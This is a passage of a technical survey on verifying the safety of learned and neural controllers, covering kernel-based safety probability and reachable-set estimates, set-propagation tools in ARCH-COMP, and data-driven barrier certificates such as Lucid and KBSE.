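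Errors can also build up faster than the lemma allows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in one expectation and $s$ the largest sum of the absolute weights at any state. Each backward step multiplies the existing error by up to $s$ and adds $\varepsilon$, so the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+s+s^2+\dots+s^{T-1}).$$

This equals $T\varepsilon$ if $s=1$. If $s=1.05$, it is $12.6\,\varepsilon$ after ten steps and useless after 600. Negative weights increase $s$, and in the lane example the normalised weights at an offset of $-1$ have $s=2.5$. The bound must also hold at all the observed next states at once, because the recursion passes through them. With 2,500 such states, this requirement nearly doubles the second term.

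In practice, $B(x)$ is more useful for finding where the data are sparse than as a guarantee. Running new rollouts from a few important states is an easy way to check the estimate itself. Schön and colleagues instead seek a guarantee by using a robust version of the embedding that allows for a set of distributions around the estimate.

### The SReachTools module and SOCKS

Two open-source packages implement the method. One is SReachTools, a Matlab toolbox for stochastic reachability. In *SReachTools Kernel Module*, Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020) add two algorithms to it, *KernelEmbeddings* and *KernelEmbeddingsRFF*. The second uses random Fourier features. The user supplies the transitions, the policy's actions, the horizon and the safe and target sets, which may change from step to step. The module returns the probability for a chosen starting state.

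Both algorithms use only the squared-exponential kernel, with a default length scale of 0.1 and $\lambda=1$. These defaults suit only variables that are scaled appropriately. If an aircraft's position were in metres, for example, the kernel would treat two points a metre apart as unrelated. For one starting state of the double integrator, Thorpe and colleagues report a computation time of 0.72 seconds with 2,500 transitions, within the range of 0.25 to 3.71 seconds for the toolbox's older methods. However, the older methods solve a different problem, because they also search for the best controls.

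SOCKS, a Python package with a wider scope, includes the function *kernel_sr*. For a fixed policy, the function takes the transitions and a list of states and returns an estimated probability for each state and time step. Users can choose the terminal-hitting or the first-hitting problem. Setting the target equal to the safe set in the terminal-hitting problem gives the probability of staying safe. The documented output doesn't include a confidence bound.

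Another function in the package chooses the best action at each step from a list of permitted ones. On a double integrator with 2,500 transitions, 16 steps and 10,000 starting states, it took about 3 seconds. Its results need extra caution because choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select overestimates. The package can process large datasets in batches to save memory, but the 2022 release did not include random Fourier features. The developers still warn that SOCKS is at the alpha stage and that some algorithms may not work as intended.

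## Outlining the states a neural controller can reach

An engineer can also fix a set of starting states and ask which states the closed loop can reach from them. The forward reachable set at step $N$ contains every state the closed loop can be in after $N$ steps. If none of these sets up to the horizon intersects the unsafe set, the controller is safe up to the horizon for every one of those starting states.

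The kernel method uses sampled runs to estimate the set of states a neural controller can reach. Set propagation instead uses the network's weights and the equations of motion to compute a set that provably contains every reachable state.

### A kernel that can outline any closed set

Suppose we run the closed loop $M$ times from random starting states and record the end states $x_1,\dots,x_M$. The support of their distribution is the smallest closed set with probability one. Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2021) treat this support as the reachable set in *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels*. They estimate it with a method from *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo, 2012).

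An RKHS separates a closed set $C$ if, for every point $x$ outside $C$, it contains a function that is zero on all of $C$ but not at $x$. A kernel is completely separating if its RKHS separates every closed set.

The squared-exponential kernel does not have this property. Its functions are so smooth that any of them that is zero on a small ball is zero everywhere, so none can mark the outside of a solid region. The Abel kernel does have it:

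$$k(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\ell}\Bigr).$$

This kernel uses the unsquared distance, so each similarity bump has a sharp peak. Its RKHS contains smooth functions that vanish outside a ball of any chosen size, and a small enough ball around any point outside $C$ does not touch $C$.

From the end states one computes

$$\hat F(x)=k_x^\top(K+\lambda M I)^{-1}k_x$$

and accepts every $x$ for which $\hat F(x)$ is at least as large as the smallest of the values $\hat F(x_1),\dots,\hat F(x_M)$. Every sampled end state is therefore in the estimate.

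Since $k(x,x)=1$, $\hat F(x)$ equals $1-\sigma^2(x)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a Gaussian process with noise variance $\lambda M$. The estimate is therefore the set of points where this variance is no larger than its maximum over the samples. The variance doesn't depend on observed values, which suits this problem because the data are points without values.

Thorpe and colleagues set $\ell=0.1$ and $\lambda=1/M$. If two runs of a vehicle end at offsets of 0 and 0.1 from the lane centre, $\hat F$ is 0.52 at both offsets and 0.31 halfway between them. The estimate therefore contains only the two sampled points, even if the vehicle can end up anywhere between them. No other choice of $\ell$ or $\lambda$ changes this for two samples on a line. In a larger sample, the most isolated end state lowers the threshold, so the estimate also includes the gaps between end states that are close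 together.

### What convergence promises

De Vito and colleagues prove that, as $M$ grows, the Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the support goes to zero with probability one. This is the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set, so how far the estimate falls short of the support and how far it extends beyond it both shrink to zero.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and at any finite sample size the estimate can miss reachable states. Thorpe and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not guaranteed to be either an over-approximation or an under-approximation. If the system enters some region in 1 per cent of runs, a sample of 50 runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including none that enter it.

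The theorem also requires that the states lie in a compact space and that $\lambda$ go to zero no faster than about $\log M/\sqrt M$. The experiments use $\lambda=1/M$, which goes to zero faster, so the theorem does not cover them.

For a suitable $\lambda$ there is a finite-sample bound as well. With probability at least $1-2e^{-\delta}$,

$$\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|\le D\,M^{-s/(2s+b+1)} ,$$

where $F$ is the function that $\hat F$ approximates, equal to 1 exactly on the support. The numbers $s$ and $b$ describe how the kernel and the distribution fit together, and $D$ depends on them and on $\delta$. Nobody knows these numbers when the distribution is unknown. The bound also limits the error of a function and not the distance between two sets, and De Vito and colleagues warn that the first does not imply the second.

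One can still work out how weak the bound is. If the end states fill a region of $n$ dimensions roughly evenly, the Abel kernel has $b=n/(n+1)$ and $s$ must be below $1/(n+1)$, so the exponent is smaller than $1/(2n+3)$. With four state variables, the exponent is below $1/11$, and halving the bound takes more than 2,000 times as many samples. At 90 per cent confidence, $D$ is at least about 6, so the bound falls below 1, the largest possible error, only after some 350 million samples.

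Testing an estimate on new runs gives a usable result much sooner. If the estimate is fixed beforehand, a few hundred new runs are enough for the binomial condition to limit the share of runs that end outside it, although the runs that do could still be the ones that collide.

### A docking spacecraft and two neural controllers

Thorpe and colleagues tried the method on three systems.

| System | Controller | State variables | Runs | Steps | Time (s) |
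|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Docking spacecraft | planned thrust sequence | 4 | 100 | 5 | 1.6 |
| TORA | neural network | 4 | 50 | 200 | 52.9 |
| Quadrotor | neural network | 12 | 50 | 50 | 12.8 |

The spacecraft approaches another one while Gaussian noise of a known size disturbs its motion, so one can calculate the distribution of the end states. The estimate looked similar to the variance ellipses of that distribution. However, the support of a Gaussian distribution is the whole space, so the ellipses are not the reachable set as the paper defines it, and the convergence theorem does not apply. The comparison does show that the estimate roughly follows the region where most runs end.

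TORA is a cart on a spring, and the controller steadies the cart by turning a weight inside it. The simulated trajectories started from a small box of states, and the estimate enclosed them. If the estimate was fitted to these same trajectories, this check could not have failed, because the threshold admits every sampled state. In a second version with bounded noise, the estimated sets were larger.

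The quadrotor shows how much the estimate depends on the length scale. Its starting states fill a box of side 0.05 in twelve dimensions, so two starting states are typically 0.07 apart and have a similarity of about 0.5. A second version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every variable at each step. The noise of the last step alone puts two end states about 0.24 apart, which gives a similarity of 0.09. If all 50 end states were this far apart, $\hat F$ would be about 0.26 at the centre of the cloud. With $\lambda=1/M$ the threshold is never below 0.5, so the estimate would leave out the centre, where the vehicle is most likely to be.

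The paper contains no timed comparison with another tool.

### Pushing an interval through one neuron

Set propagation starts from a set that contains all the starting states. At each step, it computes a set containing every action the network can choose from the current set, layer by layer, and then a set containing every next state. The method is sound if these sets never omit a possible trajectory. If none of them touches the unsafe set, the controller is certified safe. If one does, the controller may still be safe, because the overlap may contain no reachable state. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that no method can avoid such inconclusive results altogether, since exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems.

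A network with a single ReLU neuron is enough to show where the extra states come from. Let a vehicle's offset $x$ from the lane centre lie between $-1$ and 1, and let the controller correct only positive offsets, so that the next offset is

$$x^+=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

A negative offset stays as it is and a positive one becomes zero. After one step, the true set of offsets is $[-1,0]$, and it never changes again.

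Interval arithmetic gives a much larger set because it ignores how the action depends on the state. The neuron's output lies in $[0,1]$, and subtracting that interval from $[-1,1]$ gives $[-2,1]$. Reaching $-2$ would require a correction of 1 at an offset of $-1$, which the controller never makes. The next step gives $[-3,1]$, and the lower end keeps falling by 1 per step. If the lane's edges are at $\pm 1.5$, the proof fails at the first step, although the vehicle never leaves the lane.

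A better enclosure approximately preserves the connection between $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between $x/2$ and $x/2+1/2$. The next offset then lies between $x/2-1/2$ and $x/2$, which gives $[-1,0.5]$. The only error left is the width of the band around the neuron's graph. Repeating the calculation gives $[-1,0.33]$, so the vehicle provably stays in its lane.

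### Star sets and Taylor models

A star set removes the remaining error by splitting. It has the form

$$\Bigl\{\,c+\sum_i\alpha_iv_i \;:\; C\alpha\le d\,\Bigr\},$$

with a centre $c$, directions $v_i$ and linear constraints on the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The starting interval is the star with $c=0$, $v=1$ and $-1\le\alpha\le1$. A layer's weights and biases change only $c$ and the $v_i$. At the neuron the star splits in two. For $\alpha<0$ the output is 0 and the next offset is $\alpha$. For $\alpha\ge0$ the output is $\alpha$ and the next offset is $\alpha-\alpha=0$. Together the two pieces give exactly $[-1,0]$. The cancellation works because the state and the action share the same $\alpha$.

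The number of stars can double at every neuron whose input could be positive or negative. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) therefore offer a version that needs less computation because it replaces all the stars after each step with the smallest box around them.

The test case was an emergency braking system with two state variables, the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. With the car starting about 97 metres away at about 25 metres per second, the exact method took 831 seconds to compute 50 steps and the faster one took 104 seconds, with almost the same bounds. Older methods based on intervals and polyhedra produced sets too large to be useful after two steps. As in the lane example, this happened because a second network converts the brake command and the speed into an acceleration, and the older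 methods lose the connection between those two inputs.

Tran and colleagues then raised the starting speed until the proof failed. They could certify speeds up to 26 metres per second when the car started 90 to 100 metres away, but only up to 10 when it started 40 to 50 metres away. By their braking formula, full braking stops a car travelling at 31 metres per second within 40 metres. The controller may explain the difference, since its training runs started about 100 metres away at 25 to 28 metres per second. Or the analysis may have been too loose at short distances.

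Stars are exact only for ReLU networks and linear dynamics. For nonlinear dynamics, many tools use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval proven to contain the approximation error. For example, $\sin x$ differs from $x-x^3/6$ by less than 0.0001 whenever $|x|\le0.4$, so a tool can calculate with the polynomial and add an error interval of $\pm0.0001$. The polynomial records how the current state depends on the starting state, which a plain interval would lose. The error intervals still accumulate over many steps.

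### The tools in 2025 and 2026

In the yearly ARCH competition, developers run verification tools on shared benchmarks, and one category covers neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists CORA, which uses curved variants of zonotopes, and POLAR, which uses polynomial arithmetic, as newcomers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools, including NNV, which contains the star method.

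Neither NNV nor POLAR took part in 2026. NNV's developers have meanwhile extended it to other kinds of networks, including malware classifiers, according to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*.

The 2026 results come from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, for which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on the same hardware. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof.

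| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, stay in a box | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | no proof | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | no proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | no proof |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
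| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | no result | no proof |

The TORA runs start from the same box as the kernel test. The kernel estimate took 52.9 seconds in 2021 on different hardware, so for this system a proof now takes no more time than an estimate.

Several of these proofs depend on cutting the starting set into boxes. JuliaReach used 240 boxes for TORA, and CROWN-Reach used 1,024 for the quadrotor. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of uncertain variables, much as the number of cells in a grid does.

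Some proofs cover only a small part of the intended starting set. For a cart with a pole, CORA succeeded after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume. JuliaReach certified the quadrotor only after shrinking six ranges to a hundredth of their size.

No tool has solved the spacecraft docking problem, although its dynamics are linear. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the speed can be 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2 per cent is enough to make the proof fail. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of the limit. The set computed by CORA also grew rapidly with time.

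The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously rather than at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, the controller of a single pendulum violates its requirement, but the other three tools prove that the sampled version meets it, so a certificate holds only for the timing assumed in the proof.

All the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach cut its time for TORA from 232 to 66 seconds.

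### What each method needs

The kernel method needs only the end states of runs. The controller can be a black box, the runs can come from the real machine, and the noise can have any distribution. But the runs must be independent and start from the states of interest.

Set propagation needs the network's weights, the equations of motion and limits on every disturbance. A user who assumes Gaussian noise has to truncate it and account separately for the probability of exceeding the cut-off. Given these inputs, the computed set contains every state the model can reach. If the real car brakes less sharply than the model, it can leave the set, unless the disturbance limits allow for the difference.

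A kernel estimate can also stay clear of the unsafe set even though the controller is unsafe, while a propagated set can touch it even though the controller is safe. For most benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none violates the requirement.

When simulation finds no violation but the proof still fails, changing the controller may help more than running the verifier for longer. In the navigation benchmark, training on whole sets of states instead of single states cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action per cell, so there are no neuron outputs to enclose. When a proof fails, their method searches backwards for a step at which a different action would have kept the computed sets safe, and changes the action only in the cells concerned. Repaired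 controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car passed the verification that the originals had failed.

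## Certifying a lower bound on safety with a barrier function

The kernel methods described so far estimate a safety probability or a reachable set, but without guarantees at a finite sample size. A barrier certificate is a function whose values give a guaranteed lower bound on the safety probability, and this single bound holds for every state in an initial set. Schön and colleagues construct such a function from observed transitions, without equations of motion.

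### Three conditions and a bound

Let $X_0$ be the initial set, $X_u$ the unsafe set and $T$ the number of steps. A function $B$ that is never negative is a barrier certificate if, for some constants $0\le\eta<1$ and $c\ge0$:

1. $B(x)\le\eta$ for every state in $X_0$.
2. $B(x)\ge1$ for every state in $X_u$.
3. $\mathbb E[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\le B(x)+c$ for every state in the domain.

To derive the bound, follow a run until it first enters the unsafe set and freeze it there. The value of $B$ starts at $\eta$ or less, and its expectation grows by at most $c$ per step, so after $T$ steps the expectation is at most $\eta+cT$. The frozen runs have a value of at least 1 and all other runs have a value of at least 0. The expectation is therefore at least as large as the probability of having entered the unsafe set, which gives

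$$P_{\text{safe}}\ge 1-(\eta+cT).$$

Harold Kushner proved this bound in 1967. If $c=0$, it holds for any number of steps.

The earlier lane example shows how far the bound can fall below the true safety probability even when the dynamics are known exactly. The vehicle goes from 0 metres to 0 or 1, and from 1 metre to 0 or the unsafe 2, with equal probability. Suppose a vehicle that leaves the lane stays out. The values $B(0)=0$, $B(1)=\tfrac13$ and $B(2)=1$ grow by $\tfrac16$ on average from both safe offsets, so the bound over two steps is $1-\tfrac26=0.67$. No other choice of values gives a better bound, but the true safety probability is 0.75. The two differ because a quarter of the runs end safely at 1 metre, and each contributes a third of a failure to the bound's estimate. Over six steps the best bound is zero, while the probability of staying in the lane is 0.33.

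A function that may change from step to step avoids this loss because it can be zero at all safe states in the last step. The backward recursion for the safety probability computes such a function. Romao, Hota and Abate (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*, kept that recursion and took the worst case over a set of distributions at each step. A barrier certificate is somewhat less accurate, but it needs only one function and two constants for the whole horizon.

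The proof also assumes that the state never leaves the domain on which the conditions hold. Gaussian noise can push the state outside it, so a careful user either adds the probability of leaving to the risk or treats everything outside the domain as unsafe.

### A ball around the kernel estimate

Only the growth condition involves the unknown dynamics. The conditional mean embedding replaces the expectation with a weighted sum over the observed next states, $\sum_i w_i(x)B(y_i)$. This sum is an estimate, so Schön and colleagues require the condition to hold for every system whose embedding lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the estimated one. These embeddings form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, called the ambiguity set.

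The distance is an RKHS norm, here for functions that assign an embedding to each state. As with ordinary functions, closeness in norm implies closeness at every state. If $\mu$ is the true embedding and $\hat\mu$ the estimate, then

$$\|\mu(x)-\hat\mu(x)\|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{k(x,x)} .$$

The error in the expected value of $B$ is an inner product, which cannot exceed the product of the two norms:

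$$\mathbb E[B(x_{t+1})\mid x]-\sum_iw_i(x)B(y_i)=\langle B,\mu(x)-\hat\mu(x)\rangle\le\varepsilon\,\|B\|\sqrt{k(x,x)} .$$

Let $\bar B$ be an upper limit on $\|B\|$ and $\kappa$ an upper limit on $\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. The growth condition then holds for every system in the ball if

$$\sum_iw_i(x)B(y_i)+\varepsilon\bar B\kappa\le B(x)+c .$$

If the ball contains the true system with confidence $1-\rho$, the bound on the safety probability holds with the same confidence.

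This extra term limits the safety probability that can be certified. An average of values of $B$ cannot be lower than the smallest value, so if the kernel estimate is a true average, the condition at the state where $B$ is smallest requires $c\ge\varepsilon\bar B\kappa$. The certified probability is then at most $1-T\varepsilon\bar B\kappa$. The barrier must also reach 1 on the unsafe set, and a function's value is at most its norm times $\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. If the kernels for current and next states have the same amplitude, $\bar B\kappa$ is therefore at least 1, and no barrier can certify more than $1-T\varepsilon$. Certifying 99 per cent over 100 steps requires a radius $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 or less.

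### Why a linear program is enough

The best barrier is the one with the smallest $\eta+cT$. Finding it is hard because $B$ is an unknown function and every state adds a constraint. Schön and colleagues tried the solver dReal and several global optimisers on a minimal example, and none finished in a reasonable time.

They therefore restrict $B$ to a sum of waves with fixed frequencies:

$$B(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_{j=1}^M\alpha_j\cos(\omega_j\cdot P(x))+\beta_j\sin(\omega_j\cdot P(x)),$$

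where $P$ rescales the domain to a unit cube. These waves come from the same expansion of the squared-exponential kernel as random Fourier features, except that the frequencies lie on a regular grid instead of being random. The only unknowns are the $2M+1$ coefficients, which enter linearly. One can collect them in a vector $b$ and write $B(x)=\phi(x)^\top b$. The kernel estimate of the next value is also linear in $B$, so it becomes $\phi(x)^\top Hb$ with a matrix $H$ that one computes once from the data. All the conditions are then linear in $b$, $\eta$ and $c$.

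There are still infinitely many of them, one for each state. But a sum of waves with a highest frequency $f$ cannot form an arbitrarily narrow spike between closely spaced points. If $B$ lies between $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$ on a lattice with $Q$ points in each of $n$ dimensions, then everywhere

$$\Bigl|B(x)-\frac{B_{\max}+B_{\min}}2\Bigr|\le C\,\frac{B_{\max}-B_{\min}}2,\qquad C=\Bigl(1-\frac{2f}{Q}\Bigr)^{-n/2}.$$

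In a two-dimensional benchmark with $f=6$, Schön and colleagues use 520 lattice points per dimension, which gives $C=1.024$. If the values at the lattice points are between 0 and 1, the values elsewhere are between $-0.012$ and 1.012. The program tightens each condition accordingly, so checking the lattice points is enough. The method allows as few as 13 points per dimension, but then $C=13$, and the values elsewhere could be anywhere from $-6$ to 7.

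The lattice for this benchmark has about 270,000 points, and the same spacing in four dimensions would need 73 billion. Schön and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth, which the fast Fourier transform only mitigates. They argue that building the barrier from waves at least avoids the need for an exponential number of similarity bumps. But the bases in their experiments contain all combinations of 6, 10 or 5 frequencies per dimension, so the number of waves also grows exponentially. Six frequencies in nine dimensions give about ten million combinations.

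Three steps fall short of a complete proof. The matrix $H$ keeps only the frequencies that the barrier uses, which smooths the kernel estimate, and the bound does not account for the resulting error. Schön and colleagues list this as an open problem. Conditions that apply only to part of the domain, such as the initial set, need another coefficient for the influence of lattice points outside that part. The suggested method for computing it is particle swarm optimisation, a search heuristic that may miss the largest value. The user also has to choose $\bar B$ first, then check that the solution's norm does not exceed it.

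### From 36 to 50 per cent on a two-dimensional system

The first benchmark has the dynamics

$$x_1^+=x_1+0.1\,x_2+w_1,\qquad x_2^+=x_2+0.1\bigl(\tfrac13x_1^3-x_1-x_2\bigr)+w_2,$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each variable. The initial and unsafe sets are close together, and the horizon is five steps. From 1,000 transitions and with a radius of 0.001, Schön and colleagues computed two barriers.

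| Coefficients | $\eta$ | $c$ | Certified safety probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 71 | 0.277 | 0.072 | 36.3% |
| 199 | 0.263 | 0.047 | 50.0% |

The bound in the first row is $1-(0.277+5\times0.072)=0.363$. Nearly all of the improvement in the second row comes from the lower growth constant, which raises the bound by about 12.5 percentage points over five steps, while the lower $\eta$ adds 1.4.

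In 10,000 simulated runs from the single state $(1,\,0.5)$, the system stayed safe with an estimated probability of 85 to 88 per cent. The certified bound of 50 per cent may be lower partly because it covers all initial states, some of which may be more dangerous than the simulated one. The rest of the gap comes from the method being conservative. The initial and unsafe sets are so close that a barrier made of a few low-frequency waves cannot rise steeply enough between them, so $\eta$ stays at 0.263. The growth constant lowers the bound by another 23.5 percentage points, because the method adds the largest growth anywhere in the domain at each of the five steps, even for runs that never visit the states where it occurs.

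The radius accounts for little of the gap. With $\bar B=7$ and $\kappa=1$, it adds 0.007 per step, or 3.5 percentage points in total for the same barrier. Schön and colleagues point out that the gap might remain even with infinitely many waves and unlimited data, and the lane example confirms this. Methods that divide the state space into ever smaller cells do converge to the true probability.

### An overtaking car with a neural controller

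In the second benchmark, a car overtakes another. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, it moves at a constant speed of 1, and each step lasts 0.5 time units. The controller is a neural network with two layers of 200 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. From 1,000 transitions, Schön and colleagues obtained $\eta=0.463$ and $c\approx0$ with a radius of 0, which certifies a safety probability of at least 53.7 per cent over five steps. They state that this result holds only for the empirical model, the system described by the kernel estimate. With a radius of 0.021, the certified probability fell to 5.07 per cent.

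The true safety probability in this benchmark is practically 1 for any controller. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software used in these experiments, lists the sets. The car starts at least 5 units from the nearest unsafe state, which is the edge of the road, and 37 units from the other vehicle. It travels 2.5 units in five steps. Noise would have to move it the remaining 2.5 units to the edge, but the noise's standard deviation after five steps is only about 0.02 in each direction. Even a controller that steered at random would pass, so the result doesn't measure how well the network overtakes.

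The 5.07 per cent is also suspicious. With $\bar B=6.1$ and $\kappa=7$, the extra term is $0.021\times6.1\times7=0.897$ per step. By the earlier argument, if the kernel estimate were a true average, the bound could be at most $1-5\times0.897$, which is negative. The bound can be positive only because the estimate is not a true average.

This is probably because the estimate shrinks to zero far from the data. The length scales for the two position coordinates are 0.054 and 0.094, on a domain 89 units long and 26 wide. If these length scales are in the units of the state, as in the example code in Casablanca and colleagues' conference slides, about 94 per cent of positions have no sample within three length scales. At those positions, the estimate of any barrier's next value is close to zero. A barrier that equals 0.9 everywhere would then appear to drop by about 0.9 at each step, and would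 satisfy the robust condition even though its real value never changes.

Because a barrier bounds the probability of becoming unsafe, this shrinkage leads to an underestimate of the risk. It also puts the true system outside the ball. Where the estimate is near zero and the noise is small, the true embedding is about $\sqrt{k(x,x)}$ from the estimate, and a radius of 0.021 covers only 2.1 per cent of that distance.

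Checking the sum of the kernel weights at states between the samples would reveal the problem. One could also estimate the expectation of $B-1$ and add the 1 back, so that missing data would raise the estimated risk. With these length scales, the resulting safety bound would probably not be positive.

### The radius and the confidence level

The theorem assumes that the user knows a radius for which the ball contains the true system with confidence $1-\rho$. Schön and colleagues consider the theoretical formulas for this radius too conservative in practice and note that users often choose it by hand or calibrate it by resampling the data. They give no confidence level for the radius of 0.001 in the first benchmark or for any radius up to 0.021 in the second.

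Without a confidence level, the result is conditional. For the first benchmark, every initial state has a safety probability of at least 50 per cent if the true embedding lies within 0.001 of the estimate. The method does not establish how likely that condition is to hold. At radius 0, it holds only if 1,000 noisy samples have produced the exact embedding, which practically never happens.

A simpler problem gives an idea of the radius that a proof might need. Suppose all $N$ transitions start from the same state, so that one only has to estimate a single distribution, and suppose the kernel has amplitude 1. A standard result, which Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use for their radius, then gives

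$$\varepsilon=\frac{1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\rho)}}{\sqrt N} .$$

For 1,000 transitions and 90 per cent confidence, this is about 0.1, a hundred times the radius in the first benchmark. With $\bar B=7$, the extra term would be 0.7 per step, and the bound would be vacuous after two steps. A 99 per cent certificate over 100 steps requires a radius of 0.0001, which would take about a billion transitions from that one state.

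The formula gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. But the real problem is also harder, because the 1,000 transitions have to cover the whole domain. Schön and colleagues list tighter radii at high confidence as future work.

### Lucid

Casablanca and colleagues built the open-source tool Lucid to carry out the whole procedure. It is written in C++ and has a Python interface called PyLucid. The user supplies the transitions, the domain, the initial and unsafe sets and the number of steps. Lucid fits the kernel estimate, builds the linear program, passes it to a solver such as Gurobi and returns the barrier, $\eta$, $c$ and the certified probability. The project page, *LUCID*, has a demonstration that runs in the browser and a warning that features may change without notice.

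Casablanca and colleagues tested Lucid on four systems with 1,000 transitions each. "Over" is the overtaking car, and "Barr3" is a version of the first benchmark above. For each system, the table gives the best result and the lowest result among the kernel and program settings they list.

| System | State variables | Steps | Settings listed | Lowest bound | Best bound | Time for the best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
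| Linear | 1 | 15 | 10 | 74.87% | 93.07% | 1 s |
| Barr2 | 2 | 5 | 21 | 44.69% | 63.17% | 4 min 38 s |
| Barr3 | 2 | 5 | 41 | 27.17% | 51.63% | 3 min 20 s |
| Over | 3 | 5 | 10 | 10.19% | 53.66% | 93 min 56 s |

Simulation from selected starting states gave safety probabilities of roughly 95 to 100 per cent. The linear system halves its state at each step and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts within 0.5 of zero and becomes unsafe at 0.9, so even from the worst start, it would take noise of more than six standard deviations to make the system unsafe on the first step. The true safety probability is therefore almost exactly 1, compared with the certified lower bound of 93.07 per cent.

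All these bounds apply to the empirical model. They also vary greatly with the settings, and the best one is not necessarily the most trustworthy. As with trying many boundaries on one sample, keeping the best of 41 bounds could lower the confidence from 99 per cent to 59 per cent. For the overtaking car, one listed setting has a length scale of 12,583 along a road 89 units long, yet the growth constant rounds to zero, as it does in all ten settings. A real constraint on the car's motion should be affected by such a setting, so this is further evidence that the growth condition has little effect in that benchmark.

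Anyone who reuses a published certificate should check which sets it covers. For Barr2, the formulas give the initial disc a squared radius of 0.4 and the unsafe disc a squared radius of 0.3. The configuration file uses these values as the radii themselves, which doubles the gap between the discs from about 0.5 to 1.0. If the file produced the published result, the 63.17 per cent applies to the easier problem.

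When the user knows the dynamics, Lucid can pass the finished barrier to dReal for an independent check. In the linear example, the formula supplied is $x/2$, the motion without noise. But the growth condition applies to the average of $B$ over the noise, which generally differs from the value of $B$ at the average next state. Unless the software adds the noise itself, dReal checks a different condition from the one the bound depends on.

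Lucid verifies an existing policy. The theorem also allows a free choice of action at each state, but the action then enters the growth condition through the kernel. The kernel is nonlinear, so the linear program no longer applies. Schön and colleagues expect that searching for a safe policy will generally need nonlinear optimisation.

### Learning the policy and the barrier together

Majumdar and colleagues published a method in May 2026 that does look for a policy. Kernel-based safe exploration, or KBSE, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates a barrier while the policy is still learning:

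1. Run the current policy and store the transitions.
2. Draw 500 or 2,000 of them at random, label each state as safe or unsafe, and fit a kernel function $B$ to the labels.
3. Set $\eta$ to the value of $B$ at the initial state and $\nu$ to its smallest value on the unsafe set. Compute $c$ from the growth condition with the extra term for the ball.
4. If the system is in an unsafe state, fit a linear model to the last 500 transitions and replace the policy's action by the closest one that should bring $B$ down to $\nu$ or lower.
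5. Update the policy, and refit the barrier at regular intervals.

The barrier level on the unsafe set is now $\nu$ instead of 1, so the certified safety probability is $1-(\eta+cT)/\nu$. The fourth step of the printed algorithm begins only after the system has become unsafe, so it helps the system recover but does not prevent the violation. Kushner's bound also requires $B$ to be nonnegative, but the regression in the second step does not enforce this.

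The tests use seven simulated control tasks, from a pendulum to a humanoid robot with 376 state variables. The humanoid, for example, must keep its centre of mass above a certain height. Majumdar and colleagues compared the final policies with those of four other safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Cost measures violations per test episode, and the last column gives the lowest cost among the four other algorithms.

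| Task | State variables | Certified probability | Violations in training | Reward, KBSE | Best other reward | Cost, KBSE | Lowest other cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.643 | 4,211 | −165 | −120 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 0.572 | 342 | 93 | 94 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 0.972 | 24 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.958 | 5,250 | 3,204 | 2,992 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
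| Walker | 17 | 0.915 | 7,289 | 3,820 | 2,042 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.729 | 105,113 | 5,820 | 1,404 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.872 | 923 | 5,483 | 5,470 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

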